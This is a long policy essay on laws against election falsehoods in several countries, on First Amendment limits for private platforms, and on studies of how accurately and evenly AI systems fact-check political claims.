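Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019, which the country's Court of Appeal upheld in 2021, lets ministers make the first judgment about whether a statement is false. A minister who considers it in the public interest can order someone who has posted a false statement of fact to attach a correction, even if that person had no reason to doubt the statement. The original post stays up. Anyone who objects must first ask the minister to reconsider and can then appeal to the High Court. Disobeying an order is a crime. During an election,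 senior civil servants exercise these powers instead of ministers, which reduces the conflict of interest but leaves the decision inside the government.

India tried to give a similar role to a government fact-check unit. Under rules issued in 2023, the unit could label online content about the central government's business "fake or false or misleading." A platform that kept such content up risked losing its legal immunity for what users post. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others sued. Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed in January 2024, and in September a third judge decided against the rule. The rule would have let the government judge criticism of itself, and it did not define "fake," "false" or "misleading." It also shows how a state can suppress speech without ordering anyone to remove it, by threatening the immunity of platforms that ignore its verdict.

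Wales has considered going further than section 106. A bill its government introduced in November 2025 provided for ministers to make rules against false or misleading statements of fact meant to affect a candidate's election. The word "misleading" is hard to apply, as Nevada found when it fined Bob Beers for a true advertisement.

### Features and outcomes

Constitutional differences partly explain why some of these laws survived and others did not. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so section 106's survival is weak evidence that it would satisfy American judges, and the *Grimmett* reasoning suggests that it would not. Canada's constitution allows limits on expression that the government can justify. Australia has no national bill of rights, only a freedom of political communication that judges have inferred from its constitution. Singapore's constitution lets Parliament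 restrict speech where it thinks this "necessary or expedient" for listed purposes. India's constitution also lists the permitted purposes, but preventing falsehood is not among them.

Comparisons within one country are therefore safer than comparisons between countries. The two versions of Canada's law differ only in the knowledge requirement. Every U.S. law in the table had that requirement, so it cannot explain why Michigan's fared better.

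| Law | Subject | Knowledge of falsity | Harm | Who complains | Who decides | Remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's catch-all | Anything about a candidate | Knowing or reckless | None required | Anyone | Commission, then criminal court | Reprimand, fine, prison | Struck down, 2016 |
| North Carolina | Derogatory reports about candidates | Knowing or reckless | None required | Anyone, then prosecutor | Criminal court | Misdemeanor conviction | Probably unconstitutional, 2023 |
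| Minnesota's voting law | Voting rules, including eligibility | Knowing | Intent to stop someone voting | Prosecutors or anyone injured | Court | Criminal penalty, damages, advance court order | Blocked for one group, 2026 |
| Michigan, as narrowed | Voting requirements and procedures | Intentional | Attempt to affect a vote | Prosecutor | Criminal court | Criminal penalty | Charges upheld, 2024; probation, 2025 |
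| Canada, 2019 version | Listed facts about political figures | Not required | Intent to affect the election | Election authorities | Criminal court | Fine, prison | Struck down, 2021 |
| Canada, 2021 version | Same | Knowing | Same | Same | Same | Same | Parliament's repair |
| Britain, section 106 | Candidate's personal character or conduct | Defense of reasonable belief | Purpose of affecting the result | Voters, candidates or prosecutors | Judges | Fine, injunction, voided election | Enforced against Woolas, 2010 |
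| South Australia | Facts in electoral advertising | Not required | Materially misleading | Anyone | Commissioner, then court | Retraction, fine | Upheld, 1995 |
| Singapore | Any fact | Not required for a correction | Minister's view of the public interest | No complaint needed | Minister, then court | Correction notice | Upheld, 2021 |
| India | Central government's business | Not required | None required | No complaint needed | Government unit | Platform risks its immunity | Struck down, 2024 |

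## Do the same limits bind a private company's AI?

The rulings against election falsehood laws do not bind private companies, because the First Amendment restrains only state action, and the Supreme Court reads that term narrowly. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's public-access cable channels, and state rules required it to accept programs from anyone. The nonprofit suspended two producers who had made a film criticizing it. They sued, and the Court ruled against them 5–4. The majority said a private body counts as a state actor only in a few situations, such as when the government compels it to act, when the government acts jointly with it, or when it performs a function that traditionally only government has performed, such as running elections. Judging political claims is unlikely to qualify as such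 a function, since newspapers have long done it and several judges in the election cases denied that it was the state's job.

### Platforms as editors

A company that judges posts may also have free speech rights of its own. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large social networks "filter, prioritize, and label" posts, as Justice Kagan put it (quoted in Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law-First Amendment-Speech-Internet-Social Media*). NetChoice, a trade group, challenged both laws. The Eleventh Circuit blocked most of Florida's law, while the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's, reasoning that moderation is "not speech."

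In July 2024 the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) set aside both rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains that neither appeals court had examined everything the laws applied to, so the justices sent the cases back without deciding whether the laws were constitutional. Law professor Goldman (2024) predicted in *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet* that a final answer was probably years away.

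Kagan, writing for a majority, still told the lower courts how to approach the main question. A platform that removes or demotes posts under its own standards makes expressive choices, she reasoned, much as an editor does. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, her chief precedent was a 1974 case in which the Court struck down a Florida law requiring newspapers to print replies from candidates they had attacked. Texas had said it wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms, and Kagan answered that government has no business deciding "what counts as the right balance of private expression."

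Her description of moderation included algorithms that suppress posts a platform considers deceptive, and such algorithms are close to an AI adjudicator. A state that ordered a platform to stop using one would therefore face a serious First Amendment objection. The amendment may protect a company's use of such a system even though it keeps Ohio from using one against campaign speech.

How far this protection extends is disputed. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from the privacy group EPIC, argues that the only activity a majority found clearly expressive was removing or demoting posts that break a platform's own guidelines. Justice Alito, joined by two colleagues, thought even that part of Kagan's opinion did not bind lower courts. Justice Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but raised a doubt about AI. She asked whether any human being with First Amendment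 rights has chosen to exclude a particular message if a platform's owners tell a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to remove "hateful" content and leave it to work out what that means.

In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), Justice Barrett asked whether a platform still makes a protected expressive choice when it has an AI model decide what to remove, but she did not answer. A company's best argument that the choice is its own is that it chose the model, wrote the instruction and can reverse the results, as a publisher can with an editor it hires. That argument is more convincing if the company has defined falsehood in some detail and checked how the model applies the definition. If it has told the model only to remove whatever is false, it may not know which messages it is excluding until the model has removed them.

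### California orders platforms to remove deepfakes

Government can still become involved by requiring a company to judge content. California did this in 2024 with AB 2655, the companion to the law that Judge Mendez struck down for punishing people who spread election deepfakes. In the 120 days before an election, platforms with more than a million users in the state had to take down deceptive media about candidates within 72 hours of a report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655)*. At other times they had to label it. They had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to identify it, according to California Statutes' *Development and implementation procedures for use of state-of-the-art techniques* (2024).

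The California law in effect required large networks to use an AI adjudicator, since few companies could inspect every reported video by hand in three days. Terr, writing for the free speech group FIRE in *FIRE statement on California's Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act*, said the law made platforms "censor on behalf of the state." He also objected that they had to answer every complaint within 36 hours and block substantially similar copies. Like the billboard company in 2010, a platform had little to gain from defending a stranger's message.

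X, the video site Rumble, Christopher Kohls and the Babylon Bee challenged the law. They argued that it forced platforms to censor and treated platforms as publishers of other people's posts, while the state replied that these deepfakes were unprotected lies that caused "specific tangible harms" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). On August 5, 2025, Mendez ruled against the state from the bench. He said that federal law preempted, or overrode, the whole statute and that he could save no part of it (Daily Journal, 2025, *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law*).

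AB 2655 failed because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal law that overrides inconsistent state laws. A newspaper that prints a libelous letter can be sued along with the letter's author, but Section 230 forbids courts to treat a website the same way for what its users post. A state that penalizes a platform for leaving up a user's video is holding it responsible for someone else's speech. Section 230 also protects companies from suits over removing posts in good faith and over giving people tools to filter what they see.

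Mendez left open whether the law violated the First Amendment, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects only X and Rumble. A week later the state agreed not to enforce the law against any such service, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Under the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that promise lapses if the state appeals and a higher court throws out the judgment.

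It matters that Mendez relied on Section 230 to strike down AB 2655, because Congress can change that statute but not the First Amendment. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. If Congress copied AB 2655 into federal law, Section 230 would not block it, and a court would have to decide whether the First Amendment allows government to order private companies to find and remove political falsehoods. The rulings against Ohio and Minnesota suggest that it does not, but Mendez's ruling on AB 2655 does not support that conclusion.

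Section 230 also protects platforms, not the people who post on them, so Kohls could not use it to make a company restore his video. It covers only other people's content. If a platform's model writes a note calling a post false, the note is probably the platform's own content, and a speaker it defames might be able to sue. Lawyers have assumed that content outside Section 230 would count as the platform's protected expression. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that an August 2026 ruling on California's limits on addictive feeds for children puts that assumption in doubt.

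Even where Section 230 applies, a company may have to spend years in court to use it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it immunity in a case about harm to young users. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that smaller services will suffer most because they cannot afford long lawsuits. These services would also have the strongest reason to let software remove anything that draws a complaint.

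### Pressure without an order

Officials can get speech removed without passing a law. In the 1950s Rhode Island created a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but it mentioned in its letters that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers followed up. One distributor pulled the books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that this informal system violated the First Amendment, because the threat of legal sanctions had suppressed the books as effectively as a ban.

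In May 2024 the Court unanimously applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, was investigating insurers that sold policies endorsed by the gun rights group. According to the NRA, she told Lloyd's of London that she would overlook other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. Justice Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticize views they dislike and try to persuade others, but may not coerce a private company into punishing those views. The ruling let the NRA's suit continue, but an appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages.

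A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court turned away a much larger case about social media. Two states and five social media users said that White House, health and security officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Barrett, writing for six justices, held that none of the plaintiffs had standing. The platforms had begun restricting such posts before most of their contacts with officials and had their own reasons to do so, and the plaintiffs could not link a particular removal to a particular official's request. Alito, dissenting with Thomas and Gorsuch, thought one of the users had shown such a link, and called the officials' conduct coercive.

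The NRA could point to a meeting, an offer and a target, while the users in *Murthy* could see only that their posts had disappeared. AI could make it even harder to trace a removal to the government. Suppose an official persuades a company to have its model treat a health agency's statements as authoritative. The model then removes thousands of posts that the official has never seen, and no user can find a request about her own. But a written instruction leaves a dated record. If a court ordered the company to disclose it, a user could compare the model's decisions before and after the change, which is hard to do with a human moderator's judgment. She would need standing, or at least a plausible claim, before a court would order that disclosure.

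### Buying "truth-seeking" models

The federal government also sets rules on truth for the AI systems it buys. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." The White House budget office, OMB, followed in December with guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The first of its two principles requires a language model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and to indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second forbids developers to build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

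Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to put these principles into their buying procedures. Vendors must supply basic documents, including summaries of how the model was trained and tested, and give users a way to complain about answers. Agencies can also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of tests for political bias, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

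Several agencies have begun to apply it. The Department of Energy incorporated the principles in a May procurement letter, *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, drafted a standard clause that listed diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma," according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The clause would let the government test a system and suspend it until satisfied. The March draft called for commercial efforts to comply, but a June revision required contractors to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Comments on the revision closed on August 3.

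Under these terms, a federal official decides whether an AI system's answers are true, but does so as a customer, and the penalty is a lost sale. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups, regard the order's list of disfavored ideas as viewpoint discrimination. Even they concede that the list "may well be permissible" for models the government itself buys, because government can choose what speech it adopts as its own.

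That concession has a limit. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require groups that took federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use the money to control what the groups said elsewhere. A developer that sells one model to both agencies and the public may find it cheaper to adjust the model once for everyone. If so, the government's preferences about answers will reach private users without anyone ordering it. A court would probably find that hard to stop unless the contract covered the public version.

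### Truth as a consumer promise

A further federal proposal would apply directly to the private market. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which attacked the "patchwork" of state AI laws. It ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge them and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

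The FTC published a proposed policy statement on July 7, 2026. Under the proposal, a company that secretly distorts its AI system's answers to serve an ideological aim may be deceiving customers, who reasonably expect accuracy (FTC, 2026). The agency said Colorado's AI law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output, although Colorado has since revised the law. Ordinary errors caused by technical limits would not count as deception, but claiming they are rarer than they are could (Spencer Fane, *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, 2026). A company with ideological aims could avoid deceiving customers by prominently disclosing them. The official record still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed (FTC, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026).

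The proposal's strongest support is that courts have always allowed laws against fraud, including lies told to sell a product. The Federal Trade Commission has already acted against Workado for misrepresenting how accurately its software detected AI-written text. By the same reasoning, it could pursue a firm that sold an AI fact-checker with an invented accuracy rate, and no official would have to rule on whether a political claim is true.

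The proposal would go further, because the promise it enforces is often implied. Someone must decide whether a model's answer about a subject such as racial inequality departs from the truth or merely from the government's view of it. The three advocacy groups compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, so any paper with an undisclosed slant must change its editing or carry a warning. They add that a later administration could use the same power against models' answers on climate or vaccines. State Attorneys General (2026) also objected that models are not inherently unbiased and that developers have good reason to remove unlawful bias. America First Legal, a conservative group, claimed that leading models already present progressive values as neutral truth and urged the agency to adopt the statement in full, according to CyberScoop.

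The objection is stronger, at least where a company has made no specific promise. The *Alvarez* plurality refused to let government punish a statement merely for being false, and this proposal would let an agency police answers for slant, which is harder to prove than falsity. The disclosure option does not solve the problem, because a company would have to describe its own values as a departure from accuracy. Publishing a model's standing instructions would be less objectionable, and both the 2025 order and its critics treat such publication as a useful form of openness.

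### Europe's duty to explain

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates how platforms make decisions and mostly lets them choose their own rules on lawful speech. A false statement about a candidate is not illegal content under the Act unless another law makes it illegal. But a platform that removes the statement, shows it to fewer people or suspends the account must tell the user why, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether software helped make the decision.

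On all but the smallest platforms, the user then has six months to complain free of charge, and the company may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. She can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding, or to court. Platforms must publish indicators of their moderation software's accuracy and possible error rate.

This would have answered several of the complaints about Ohio's commission, which let a panel find probable cause without hearing from the speaker. It is harder to reproduce in the United States. The Florida and Texas laws also required platforms to give users individual explanations. *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* reports that the Eleventh Circuit thought explaining "millions of [decisions] per day" would be unduly burdensome and likely to chill the platforms' own speech. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, and the Supreme Court left the question for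 the lower courts. Language models weaken the burden argument because they can quickly write an explanation for every decision. But a fluent explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict, and then the user would be appealing against the wrong reason.

The European Union also puts indirect pressure on companies. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and the European Commission can fine them up to six percent of worldwide turnover for violations. Republicans on the U.S. House Judiciary Committee argued in 2025 that the Act pushes companies to suppress lawful political speech worldwide. The Act does not order companies to remove lawful falsehoods, but some might do so to avoid the risk of a fine. India tried a more direct method, tying platforms' legal immunity to the verdicts of a government fact-check unit.

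### What the platforms do now

American platforms have moved away from judging whether political claims are true. Starting in 2016, Meta paid outside fact-checking organizations to rate posts on Facebook, and later Instagram, and showed posts rated false to fewer people. On January 7, 2025, it announced that it would replace this program in the United States with Community Notes, which users write. It kept fact-checkers in other countries for the time being. Meta also limited its automated enforcement to illegal content and serious violations, and said it would wait for user reports before acting on lesser ones.

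Meta, which had been removing millions of posts a day, estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. At one million removals a day, that would be 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes. Most of the removals had nothing to do with elections, and Meta made the estimate while defending a change of policy. Even so, its automated judgment worked on a far larger scale than Ohio's commission, which received only 510 complaints in ten years.

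X had already stopped removing most false claims and relied on Community Notes. In 2023, YouTube stopped removing claims that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, and in September 2025 its parent company told Congress that it would let creators banned under its old election and COVID-19 rules apply to return. TikTok kept its fact-checking partners when it began testing user-written notes in 2025. Meta, X and YouTube kept rules against misleading people about when, where or how to vote. Without any court requiring it, these three companies have narrowed their rules on election lies to roughly the kind that American judges have been most willing to let states punish.

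### One editor or a few?

Defenders of private truth rules say that each company's rules are one competitor's choice. A user who dislikes Facebook's verdicts can post elsewhere, and no company can fine or jail her. TikTok and X support this view, since a claim that one demotes may circulate freely on the other. The Court has also refused to treat market power as a reason for government to correct the debate. In the 1974 newspaper case, it accepted that a few owners had come to dominate the press but still struck down the right of reply. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF apply the same logic to AI, arguing that concentration justifies competition enforcement but not regulation of model outputs.

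Critics reply that a few firms now judge speech for billions of people, and that voters lose the same information whether a commission or a company suppresses it. Two of the courts' arguments against official truth-finding apply readily to companies, which make mistakes and have a stake in who governs because officials regulate them. The third, that the state may not make a judgment that belongs to voters, fits less well, because a platform's verdict is a private opinion in the debate. But that answer assumes that voters will hear other opinions. It would be much weaker if competing platforms bought the same model, because a speaker who moved from one to another would meet the same mistakes.

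Meta's policy change in 2025 gave the critics another reason for concern. Trump had threatened the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with prison in 2024. When reporters asked whether the new policy was a response to his threats, Trump said, "Probably." Meta presented the change as a return to free expression, and Zuckerberg had complained in 2024 that the Biden administration had pressed the company to remove COVID-19 posts. Nobody has proved that either president caused a particular decision, and after *Murthy* a user would struggle to do so. But if companies change their rules when a new administration takes office, their independence from government is a weaker safeguard than the state action doctrine assumes.

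## How accurately can AI systems judge political claims?

Courts worried that officials would misjudge political claims, and a more accurate AI system could address that concern. In the best recent tests, AI systems agree with professional fact-checkers about as often as fact-checkers agree with one another. But fact-checkers often disagree, and a system that scans every post can judge 95 percent of them correctly and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags if few posts are false. The same model would make the same mistakes whether a company or a government ran it.

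### From a post to a verdict

Suppose a social network had used an AI system to judge the slogan "Driehaus voted FOR taxpayer-funded abortion." The system would first have to pick out claims that evidence could settle. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written answers about the news, keeps a claim only if it makes sense on its own, is specific enough to check, contains a single assertion and preserves the meaning of the original. The slogan makes two assertions. The one about Driehaus's vote would pass, but the one about taxpayer funding would not, because "taxpayer-funded" has two possible meanings.

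The system would then search the open web or a stored collection for evidence and compare each passage it found with the claim. A prompt published with *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tells a model to mark how each passage bears on the claim, estimate how much of the claim the evidence covers, and choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting. One version runs the prompt five times with the passages in a different order each time and takes a vote, which suggests that the order can change the verdict.

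Finally, the system attaches a confidence score to its verdict and acts if the score passes a threshold that someone has set. A platform might remove a post at 0.95, label it at 0.8 and otherwise leave it alone.

Systems like this already run on X. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested one that drafts Community Notes. Grok, X's AI assistant, gathered evidence from the web and from X, and a triage step dropped posts that were not misleading. A second model wrote the note, and software checked the note's links, length and quality before submitting it.

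Each step can introduce errors. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a comparison of AI models by the fact-checking company Lenz, used claims that Lenz's platform had already rewritten to remove emotional language and ambiguity. This rewriting makes the test cleaner, but disputes over political slogans are often about the wording it removes. If a system had removed "taxpayer-funded" from the billboard, it would have checked a claim that nobody contested.

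The verdict can also depend on which documents a system finds. A system that found only the Act's rule on keeping federal money separate would probably rate the billboard false, while one that found only the tax credits might rate it true. Even with the right document, models make mistakes reading it. One public leaderboard measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarize a document. In October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so in 6.5 to 19.2 percent of summaries, as *GauntletScore* (2026) reports, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did so in 5.6 percent. Summarizing differs from fact-checking, but both require accurately reporting what a document supports.

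AI systems can also misjudge claims that are literally true but leave out important context. Nevada's ethics commission fined Bob Beers over an advertisement of this sort. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) let models label such claims, and claims with evidence on both sides, as "conflicting." The models used that label and the one for insufficient evidence less often than their instructions called for, choosing "supports" or "refutes" instead. A system with this tendency would probably call the billboard simply true or false.

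### Claims about new events

Some of the most damaging election lies appear in the last days of a campaign, when there is little evidence about them. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin et al., 2026) measured how quickly evidence arrives, using 4,392 claims that a model wrote about 737 news events from November 2025. About a third of the claims were meant to be impossible to settle. Human reviewers could settle 16 percent of the claims with the evidence available three days before the headline date, 64 percent with the evidence available on the day itself, and 66 percent three days later. The best of the 22 models tested scored 72.4 percent. The more capable models often recognized that an early claim was still unverifiable, but a platform that accepted only "true" or "false" would lose that benefit.

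In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing AI models on real rumors. Just before publishing each article, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several of Google's Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models they asked identified a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and Grok wrongly stated that the party Reform UK had not said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. Some models gave correct answers after Full Fact published its article, often citing it.

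Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. Google objected that the charity had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and OpenAI objected that the charity had not tested the ordinary version of ChatGPT. But DFRLab's earlier *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) also found errors. It examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok had given inaccurate and contradictory answers during the fighting.

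Tests on old claims can hide this weakness, because the web now contains the answers. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, gave a model evidence about claims that people had already checked. It judged 78.2 percent of them correctly when it saw only evidence published before the claim, and 84.4 percent when it could also see later evidence. They attributed about half of the gain to hindsight and the rest to the larger amount of evidence.

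The accepted verdict on a claim can also change over time. Facebook removed posts saying that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory until May 2021, after the theory had begun to attract serious attention. An AI adjudicator that applied the accepted view in 2020 would have removed those posts too.

### How often do human fact-checkers agree?

An AI system's score means little without a human score to compare it with. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), a Penn State study, compared the American fact-checking organizations Snopes and PolitiFact. Both had checked 749 of the same claims and gave identical ratings to 521 (70 percent), according to Poynter (2023). Most of the differences came from the organizations' rating scales, focus or timing, and only one real conflict remained. An earlier comparison of PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, described in *FACTors* (2025), found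 agreement on 49 of 77 shared claims (64 percent).

Fact-checking organizations choose which claims to check, and usually choose ones they can settle. Fact-checkers may agree less often on the posts that ordinary users ask about. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) had fact-checkers rate 100 posts that X users had asked AI systems to check. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren 2026) reports that agreement was 59.3 percent in a later version of the study, which used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers.

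Professional fact-checkers choose the same label about 60 to 70 percent of the time. A comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact suggests that most of their disagreements are about degree, such as whether a claim is false or mostly false. A system that removes only plainly false posts should therefore face fewer disputes than one that acts on every degree of falsehood.

### AI against the fact-checkers

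Early results were poor. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five older models on 61,514 claims in many languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most accurate at 73 percent, but it declined to judge 43 percent of the claims, so the accuracy figure must exclude those.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. It measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a label or applies it wrongly. Without outside evidence, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's models. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose to 0.90.

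That high score is less impressive because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top three search results 96 percent of the time, so a model mostly had to find it and repeat the label. The models with web search had similar help, since the two from OpenAI linked to PolitiFact's article in about 45 percent of their answers. Finding an existing fact-check would help against a lie that people keep repeating after it has been checked, but not against a new accusation made in the last week of a campaign, before anyone has published a fact-check.

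The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025, while the results for Grok on X cover somewhat newer systems and new posts. In the first version of the study by Renault and colleagues, Grok's ratings on X agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings 54.5 percent of the time, and those of Perplexity, an AI search service, 57.7 percent. Both figures were significantly below the 64.0 percent agreement among the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok that the researchers ran directly did better. In the study's later version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent among the fact-checkers. This is the best evidence that an AI system can match a human fact-checker on political posts, but the sample is small and the fact-checkers often disagreed with each other.

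Grok was much faster than people. In Wack and Warren's sample of requests from January and February 2026, it answered after a median of 59 seconds. When a questioned post displayed a Community Note, the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first request. But only 30 percent of Grok's answers linked to a source or named one. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches. A speaker who wanted to dispute a verdict without a source would not know what evidence to rebut.

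Overall scores can also hide a tendency to call true claims false. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on PolitiFact claims. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 92 percent of the false or mostly false claims but recognized only 52 percent of the true or mostly true ones. The full-sized model caught 91 percent and recognized 66 percent. The AI judge in *NewsBench*, built on the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, tended to make the same kind of error, marking some claims false that experts had accepted. If a platform used either system to remove posts, many of the errors would affect people who had told the truth.

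### The same claim put to another model

How a speaker is treated could also depend on which model a platform uses. In 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* tested five leading models with web search on 997 recent claims from Lenz's users: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Each model had to choose one of five verdicts, from "True" to "False", for each claim.

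All five models chose the same verdict on 37 percent of the claims. Pairs of models agreed between 49 and 76 percent of the time, roughly the range for human fact-checkers, although the claims and scales differ too much for a close comparison. At least two models were two or more steps apart on the rating scale for 23 percent of claims, and on 3 percent one model answered "True" and another "False". The models disagreed on 66 percent of political claims, close to the 63 percent for all claims. Gemini rated 60 percent of all the claims "True", while Perplexity's model rated only 32 percent "True".

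*Beyond Benchmarks* had no reference answers, so it measures agreement between models and cannot show which was right. Lenz sells fact-checking, so it has an interest in showing that a single chatbot is unreliable. But the confidence scores are a problem for anyone who plans to act only when a model's confidence passes a threshold. The models rated their confidence 9 or 10 out of 10 on 76 percent of their answers, although they often disagreed. They agreed more often on claims where all five were confident, so a threshold based on several models would probably work better than one based on a single model's stated confidence.

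An AI system's answer can also change with the wording of the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) asked models general knowledge questions in several phrasings. GPT-4.1 got 76.3 percent right in their original wording, but 58.5 percent right in every phrasing. These were not political questions, and GPT-4.1 is an older model. Still, The Quint describes a political argument about Indian school statistics in which rewording the question changed Perplexity's answer. A campaign could exploit this by rewording a false claim until it passed, while an honest speaker who made the same point in different words might have her post flagged.

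### Does the speaker's party matter?

Renault and colleagues examined 1.67 million requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Both systems were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters had shown the same pattern in earlier research.

This does not show whether the systems are biased. Republican accounts may have posted more false claims, or the systems and the earlier raters may share a slant. Users also chose which posts to ask about, and users of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. A better test would give a system pairs of claims that differ only in the speaker's party and have equally strong evidence.

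Evidence on the separate steps gives some reason for concern. The sources that OpenAI's search models cited in the PolitiFact test were generally reliable but leaned left, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, replied that it could not when instructed to write a passage supporting claims about Donald Trump. The final verdicts stayed stable anyway, so a slant in one step does not always affect the result.

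The companies' models also lean in different directions. Among answers that failed *NewsBench*'s test of political neutrality and had a clear lean, ChatGPT's leaned left 15.5 times as often as right, while Grok's leaned right 4.2 times as often as left. These were answers to questions about the news, so they do not show how the models would rate a claim, but they suggest that a platform's choice of model could affect which party's speakers receive more flags.

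### One million posts

When false posts are rare, most of the posts that even an accurate system flags can be true. In a hypothetical example, a platform checks a million posts, of which 2 percent are false, and its system is right 95 percent of the time on both true and false posts. The system flags 19,000 of the 20,000 false posts, but it also flags 49,000 of the 980,000 true ones, so only about 28 percent of its flags are correct.

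The share of flags that are correct is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate (the share of checked statements that are false), *s* is the share of false statements the system catches, and *f* is the share of true statements it wrongly flags. When *b* is small, the result depends mostly on *f*.

| How the system performs | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | Correct flags |
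|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 95% of both kinds | 19,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
| Right on 99% of both kinds | 19,800 | 9,800 | 67% |
| Catches 95% of false posts, flags 1 true post in 1,000 | 19,000 | 980 | 95% |
| Catches 50% of false posts, flags 1 true post in 1,000 | 10,000 | 980 | 91% |

For 95 percent of its flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one true post in a thousand. Raising the confidence threshold would reduce wrong flags but let more lies through. That could be worthwhile, because a system that caught only half the lies could still be right about nine flags in ten, as the last row shows.

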